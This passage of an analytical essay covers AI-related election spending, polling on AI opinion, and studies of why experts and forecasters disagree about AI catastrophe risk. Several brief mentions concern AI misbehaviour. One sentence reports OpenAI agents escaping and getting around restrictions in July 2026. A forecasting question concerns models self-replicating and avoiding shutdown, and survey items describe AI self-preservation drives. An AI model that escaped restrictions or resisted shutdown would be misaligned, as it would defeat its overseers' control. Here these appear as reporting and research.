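In Gage's figures, the tech right accounts for $27.9 million, and safety and populist groups for $44.4 million. The two trackers probably differ in which groups they include and how quickly they add new spending. For one Senate race, for example, Gage's figures show $3.2 million from Leading the Future's network in official records and $4.8 million in press reports.

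Neither tracker covers state elections, but *AI super PACs flood money into state elections* (Chenoweth, 2026) reports that super PACs on both sides spent money there too. Money raised also differs from money spent. Leading the Future claimed about $100 million in funding, but by mid-October it had spent $28.4 million and had a little over $20 million left. Some of the difference may be money that donors promised but never gave. The rest could have gone to state campaigns, staff and other costs. A total that included such items could exceed $100 million without contradicting either tracker.

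### What the money achieved

Leading the Future backed candidates in three competitive races in November, and all of them lost. The candidate it backed most heavily was Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina, whose Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline". Most of its winning candidates ran for safe seats. The Democrats Public First backed won, including Scott Wiener, the author of SB 1047, but most of the Republicans it backed lost.

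The populists seemed to do best. In the general election, Tomorrow Together spent against six candidates and Guardrails Alliance against five, and all of those candidates lost. Both groups targeted the Ohio Republican Jon Husted, so the losers were ten people in total, nine of them Republicans.

Democrats took more than 40 House seats from Republicans that night, so many of the nine targeted Republicans might have lost anyway. If each had an 80 per cent chance of losing without the populists' money, and the races were independent, there was a 13 per cent chance that all nine would lose. At 90 per cent each, the chance was 39 per cent. Both figures are probably too low, because a national swing affects all the races at once. The swing to the Democrats can't explain the defeat of the tenth target, Jimmy Gomez of California, because he was a Democrat.

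Groups also choose where to spend, so one that opposes vulnerable candidates or supports candidates in safe seats will look powerful. Public First's results come closer to a fair comparison because it backed candidates from both parties with similar aims. Its Democrats mostly won and its Republicans mostly lost, so party seems to have mattered more than the group's support. A better test would compare each candidate with others of the same party in similar districts where no AI group spent money.

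AI as an issue may have mattered more than the AI groups' money. Gage cites an NBC exit poll in which 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. These voters may not have changed their vote because of AI. But if worry about AI helped cause the Democratic wave, subtracting the wave from the results would also remove part of AI's effect.

### Is AI opinion dividing by party?

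The exit poll figure combines all voters, so it can't show whether Democrats and Republicans disagree. In 2025 Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network told Transformer that around 70 per cent of each party's voters were "not excited" about AI. The following May, Michael Kleinman of the Future of Life Institute told Fortune that opinion was "solidifying on both the left and the right". Both men work for groups that want more regulation, and those groups benefit if people think everyone agrees with them.

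Votes on data centres offer some independent support. Local voters decided against the industry in 40 of 41 ballot measures across ten states, and almost 20 of these were in Ohio, a state that Trump won three times. These results would have been hard to get without many Republican votes. But someone can oppose a data centre because of noise or electricity bills without having an opinion on how the government should regulate AI.

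The 2025 comparison of Bluesky with Truth Social suggests a division. It began with about 500,000 posts from Bluesky and 70,000 from Truth Social. GPT-5 extracted claims from 10,000 posts on each network and judged how positive or negative each claim was. According to the write-up, 64 per cent of claims on Bluesky were "very negative", against 15 per cent on Truth Social.

A reader objected that the accompanying graph seemed to show something else, with 64 per cent of Bluesky's claims "somewhat negative", only 15 per cent "very negative", and a larger share of very negative posts on Truth Social. A co-author agreed that this was worth pointing out and offered to pass it on, but the discussion contains no correction. If the reader is right, dislike of AI is more consistent on Bluesky but more intense among some people on Truth Social. That intensity would fit the religious and populist objections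 on the right.

The co-author was more confident that almost nobody on Bluesky had anything good to say about AI, because a search by hand had also found hardly any such posts. The analysis produced 107 points of agreement between the networks and 102 of disagreement. These similar totals mean little, because the model had looked for both in topics that were popular on both networks, and some of its points repeated others. Many Bluesky and Truth Social users had left Twitter for political reasons, so they are probably more partisan than most voters.

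Voters may also take their lead from politicians, much as people in the opinion cascade experiment followed the first few to answer. Joe Allen told Transformer that people look to politicians "for social proof, for signaling". Republican voters are still getting contradictory cues, because Trump praises AI companies while Bannon and Blackburn attack them.

Republicans and Democrats in Congress could divide over AI before their voters do. Most of the Republicans whom Public First backed lost, so fewer Republicans in the new Congress will owe the safety camp anything. Hashim and Irwin expect Leading the Future to return with a "much more partisan" plan for 2028, and the populist groups want Democrats to become the party that stands up to the AI industry. If both succeed, voters who care about AI will have to choose between the parties on the issue, even if Republican and Democratic voters still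 want much the same rules.

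## What happens when opposing camps argue at length or work together

Lobbyists and campaign groups argue to win, so their arguments are poor evidence of whether the camps understand each other. Opponents who talk patiently for weeks should end up closer together if misunderstanding causes the divide. If they understand each other and still disagree, the cause must be something else, such as different expectations, different values or distrust.

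### Eight weeks of argument

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the most thorough test in April and May 2023. In its tournament the year before, the median AI expert had put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3 per cent, while the median superforecaster, someone with an excellent record of predicting events, had put it at 0.38 per cent. Some readers suspected that the superforecasters had never properly understood the arguments for worrying.

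*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes the institute's next project, an adversarial collaboration in which 22 people from opposing sides worked together to find out why they disagreed. The 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, had all put the risk of extinction below 1 per cent. The concerned group was 11 AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the subject well, and the institute expected them to put the risk of catastrophe above 10 per cent. Open Philanthropy funded the project and recommended some members of the concerned group.

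The participants argued on a private forum for eight weeks. Every two weeks, each had a video call with someone from the other group, in which they had to summarise each other's views. The sceptics read Holden Karnofsky's essays on AI, and most of them questioned specialists from DeepMind and elsewhere. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, compared with 31 for the median concerned participant.

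Everyone forecast the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. A collapse counted as one only if it would last at least a million years.

| | Sceptics | Concerned group |
|---|---|---|
| Median at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| Median at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| Range at the end | 0.0001% to 2% | 2.4% to 55% |

Much of the fall from 25 to 20 per cent had little to do with the discussions. Six people in the concerned group lowered their forecasts, three of them because governments and the public had started to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4.

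Misunderstanding doesn't explain the result well. In a survey at the end, each group listed the other's best arguments, and these lists mostly matched the ones the other group gave for itself. Both groups, for example, listed the difficulty of killing everyone and the lack of real-world evidence as sceptical arguments. But a reader of the institute's summary noticed that the sceptics had left out one of the concerned group's arguments, that human survival would itself require many things to go right.

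The participants also got on fairly well, with little affective polarisation despite their huge difference of opinion. Seven of the 11 sceptics and six of the 11 concerned participants said they were satisfied with the other group. But the institute had picked people who argued well and paid them for their time. It had also picked the sceptics for their low forecasts, not for wanting faster AI, and several of them considered even a 1 per cent risk alarming. The result may therefore not apply to accelerationists and safety advocates who meet on Twitter.

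Scientists in other fields also find it hard to change their minds. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* asked scholars who had taken part in adversarial collaborations whether they or their opponents had changed their beliefs. About 34 per cent described a change, 24 per cent described none, and 41 per cent gave complicated answers, often saying that they now better understood when each theory applied.

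### Looking for a crux

A crux is a question whose answer would change someone's mind about a larger question. Suppose Alice puts the risk of extinction at 1 per cent and Bob at 40 per cent. Both would say 90 per cent if AI caused explosive economic growth by 2030, and less than 1 per cent if it didn't. They disagree only about whether the growth will happen, so they will agree almost completely once they find out.

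The participants and organisers came up with about 250 possible cruxes, and the participants made forecasts on the most promising. The groups disagreed on some questions whose answers would not have changed either group's estimate of the chance of catastrophe. For example, the median concerned participant gave an 80 per cent chance that by 2030 the US government would require companies to test AI systems before deploying them, while the median sceptic gave 10 per cent.

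The best crux was whether the evaluator METR or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that the most advanced models could work out how to copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid shutdown in the wild. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate its effect with a typical pair, a sceptic they call Blake and a concerned participant they call Yael.

| | Blake's risk estimate | Yael's risk estimate | Gap |
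|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 0.2% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
| If evaluators find these abilities | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| If they don't | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

Blake thought there was a 15 per cent chance that evaluators would find the abilities, and Yael thought 31.5 per cent. Combining the two gives about 22 per cent. Weighted by that probability, the expected gap is 21.7 points, which is one point, or about 4.5 per cent, smaller than before. Rosenberg and colleagues give the reduction as 5.35 per cent, apparently because they measure disagreement on a logarithmic scale.

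One question closes so little of the gap because Yael already took both possible answers into account in her estimate of 22.9 per cent. If the chance of a "yes" is 31.5 per cent, as she thinks, her estimate will on average stay the same. The expected gap shrinks only because Blake thinks a "yes" is less likely. More generally, people can't expect to change their minds in a particular direction, because they would then have a reason to change them now. A single crux can close most of a gap only if two people, like Alice and Bob, disagree a lot about what will happen but agree about what it would mean.

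The participants often disagreed about what an event would mean. Ten of the 22 thought that explosive economic growth by 2070 would signal greater danger, eight thought it would signal less, and four thought it would make no difference. Some took such growth as evidence that dangerous AI was coming, others as evidence that people could control powerful AI. Both groups included people with each opinion.

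### Whose change of mind would count

Of the questions due to be answered by 2030, the most informative for each group was whether people like themselves would change their minds. For the concerned group, it was whether at least three of five named AI safety researchers would halve their estimates of the risk. If they did, the median concerned participant would put the risk at 6 per cent, and otherwise at about 32 per cent. The median sceptic's estimate wouldn't change either way. For the sceptics, the most informative question was whether superforecasters would become more worried. That would also have influenced the concerned group, but less than a change of mind by the safety researchers.

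This could be loyalty, but Rosenberg and colleagues think it more likely that people trust their peers' reasoning and expect them to change their minds only for good reasons. An experimenter could test which explanation is right by telling participants that their peers had changed their minds after making a mistake in their calculations. Only participants who follow their peers out of loyalty should still follow them.

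The groups also disagreed about what counts as good evidence. The sceptics distrusted long theoretical arguments and started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the extinction of large mammals after humans arrived. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* adds that sceptics generally think the world is more resilient to catastrophe.

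Commenters on the institute's summary interpreted this differently. One argued that anyone who predicts a break with history needs a theory to explain it, so the concerned group's reliance on theory might not reflect a general preference for it. Another replied that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, even when there is a good excuse for making them. That commenter also suspected status bias, because safety researchers would be among the most important people in history if they were right, while the forecasters had little to lose by raising their estimates to 2 or 3 per cent.

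### What events have already tested

Some of the forecasts can now be checked. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters expected AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and experts expected it in 2030. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal standard in July 2025, about ten years earlier than the superforecasters expected and five years earlier than the experts did.

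Participants in the 2023 project estimated the chance that AI would solve new mathematical problems by 2030. The median sceptic gave 20 per cent and the median concerned participant 10. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture about distances between points that Paul Erdős had made in 1946, which probably settles the question, depending on its exact terms. This does very little to resolve the dispute over catastrophe. The median sceptic put the risk of catastrophe at 0.12 per cent if AI solved such problems and 0.10 per cent if it didn't, and the concerned group would have become slightly less worried if it did.

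The question about METR has not been settled. When OpenAI's agents escaped in July 2026, they showed that models can get around restrictions, but not that models could copy themselves and avoid being shut down. The US government has also not yet required companies to test their models before deployment.

### Similar fears over a thousand years

The two groups came much closer when the institute asked about a wider range of disasters over a longer period. The disasters included extinction, the loss of half the world's population, and a fall in average well-being below 4 on a ten-point scale. The table gives the median chance that AI would cause at least one of them.

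| Period | Sceptics | Concerned group |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 12% | 3% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 20% | 1% |
| At any time before 3023 | 30% | 40% |

The medians for the separate periods don't have to add up to the median for the whole. Widening the range of disasters made the sceptics far less dismissive, since the concerned group's forecast for this century fell from more than 150 times theirs to about five times. But the gap grew from about 20 percentage points to 27. The longer period brought the totals close together, because the concerned group expected most of the danger this century and the sceptics spread it over the next thousand years.

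Both groups thought there was about a 90 per cent chance that AI would outperform humans at more than 95 per cent of economically relevant mental tasks by 2100. Concerned participants expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future much sooner than sceptics did, with median dates of 2045 and 2450 respectively. Sceptics argued that important tasks would still need people, that robots would lag behind software, and that society might choose not to deploy powerful systems widely.

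The camps therefore do agree about the next thousand years, but this doesn't settle what to do now. Someone who expects the danger in 2045 has a much stronger reason to slow down AI this year than someone who expects it in 2450. One sceptic nevertheless thought that a 1 per cent chance of losing 60 per cent of humanity called for the same response as a 25 per cent chance, because both were "too damn high".

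### Does knowing the arguments make people worry?

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) also studied misunderstanding by asking AI experts which safety ideas they knew. Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly researchers who had published at a leading AI conference, and 111 responded.

Their answers tended to fall into two clusters. People who saw AI as a controllable tool thought that future systems would have no goals of their own, that anyone could switch off a badly behaved one, and that others overstated the risk of catastrophe. People who saw AI as an uncontrollable agent expected advanced systems to develop a drive to preserve themselves and thought AI researchers should worry about catastrophe. The clusters overlap, so they are tendencies rather than separate camps. Since 77 per cent agreed that researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks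 and 43 per cent agreed that those risks were overstated, at least about a fifth must have agreed with both statements.

People in the "tool" cluster knew less about safety research. Among respondents who knew fairly well what scalable oversight is (methods for supervising AI systems that are more capable than people), 15 per cent agreed that we can always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41 per cent of the rest. About 37 per cent of respondents knew at least a little about instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different aims will tend to pursue the same intermediate goals, such as staying switched on. Only 21 per cent knew it fairly well or better, though the abstract wrongly gives that figure as the share who had heard of it.

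There is only weak evidence for Field's suggestion that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity than from real disagreement. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated was −0.23, so knowledge accounted for only about 5 per cent of the variation in that opinion. Worry could also lead to knowledge, because people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about it. Safety researchers know terms like this from their work, and most of those in the sample had come through a single fellowship programme. The published percentages for occupation fit a total of 86 people, which would mean only eight safety researchers.

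Field also gave each participant one of four short texts, three of them warnings about technology and one an ordinary news article about AI. None had a clear effect on opinions. A few minutes' reading is a weak test, but the sceptics in the institute's project spent a median of 80 hours on the subject and hardly changed their views either.

### Facts, values and trust

Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to find where opposing arguments diverge. They took Lex Fridman podcast interviews from 2018 to 2026 and broke each guest's case into premises about current facts, forecasts, causes, definitions and values. The models then compared optimists with pessimists, including people who had never met, to find incompatible premises. A disagreement counted as a "root" if it didn't depend on another one.

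| Debate | Causes | Forecasts | Current facts | Values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existential risk | 40% | 26% | 19% | 11% |
| Jobs | 38% | 48% | 8% | 7% |
| Human relationships | 42% | 11% | 7% | 33% |

The percentages are shares of root disagreements, except that the 33 per cent for values covers all disagreements about relationships. Disagreements about definitions make up most of the remainder.

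On existential risk, the AI scientist Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy both considered extinction unacceptable, but LeCun expected AI to improve gradually enough for people to develop countermeasures, while Yampolskiy thought a single failure could be final. On companionship, Eugenia Kuyda, who founded a chatbot company, said that artificial companions could reduce loneliness. The neuroscientist Andrew Huberman preferred human contact even if they did, so more data about loneliness won't settle this disagreement.

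The difference between the debates is less certain than it appears in the table. The debate about relationships contained only 36 optimistic and 29 pessimistic conclusions, so the apparent excess of disagreement over values could be due to chance. Discussion on the podcast also tends to be technical, and guests may argue about values more elsewhere. Koçak and colleagues point out that the forecasting project also found little moral conflict, but its main questions asked for probabilities, which gave people few opportunities to disagree about values.

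Their method also has no category for distrust, which can look like a disagreement over facts. Suppose two people disagree about whether a company should release a new AI model. If one expects a 1 per cent chance of serious harm and the other 10 per cent, better tests could bring their estimates closer. If both expect 1 per cent but only one finds it acceptable, they need to negotiate. If the company's own tests found a 1 per cent risk and only one person believes the company, they need a tester they both trust, because more tests by the same company won't help.

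Trust was part of the problem in the forecasting project because the groups disagreed about whose judgement should count, even though they were all discussing probabilities. O'Connor and Weatherall's model shows how such distrust can keep honest people from agreeing. Koçak and colleagues worry that disputes about forecasts and causes could turn into conflicts of identity and values, which evidence would do much less to resolve.

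### Cooperation without agreement

Opponents can produce something useful without settling their main dispute. In April 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor published their "normal technology" essay, and the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and soon far surpasses people. That November, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote an essay for the magazine *Asterisk* with Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen, who had worked on the scenario.

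They agreed that AI would behave like a normal technology until it could match human experts at nearly everything, and that a system that could do this would not be normal if companies built and deployed it soon. They also agreed that nobody had found a way to make AI reliably follow human intentions, that AI shouldn't control critical systems, and that governments needed to know much more about what the companies were doing. They still disagreed about how quickly AI would change the economy and whether such systems were likely to arrive soon. Their disagreement resembles Alice and Bob's more than Blake and Yael's, because they agree on much of what an event would mean but disagree about whether it will happen. They could form an alliance on transparency without first resolving that disagreement.

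The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI), whose name combines the rival fields of AI safety and AI ethics, held its first conference in Paris in February 2025. It gives researchers a place to meet and start joint projects like those Bristow and colleagues recommend. Attending a conference commits people to much less than signing a joint essay, and it doesn't settle how the two fields should share money and attention. At Robbers Cave, solving shared problems reduced hostility but eating together did not. A conference is more like the shared meals, unless attendees from both fields go on to work on something they both need.
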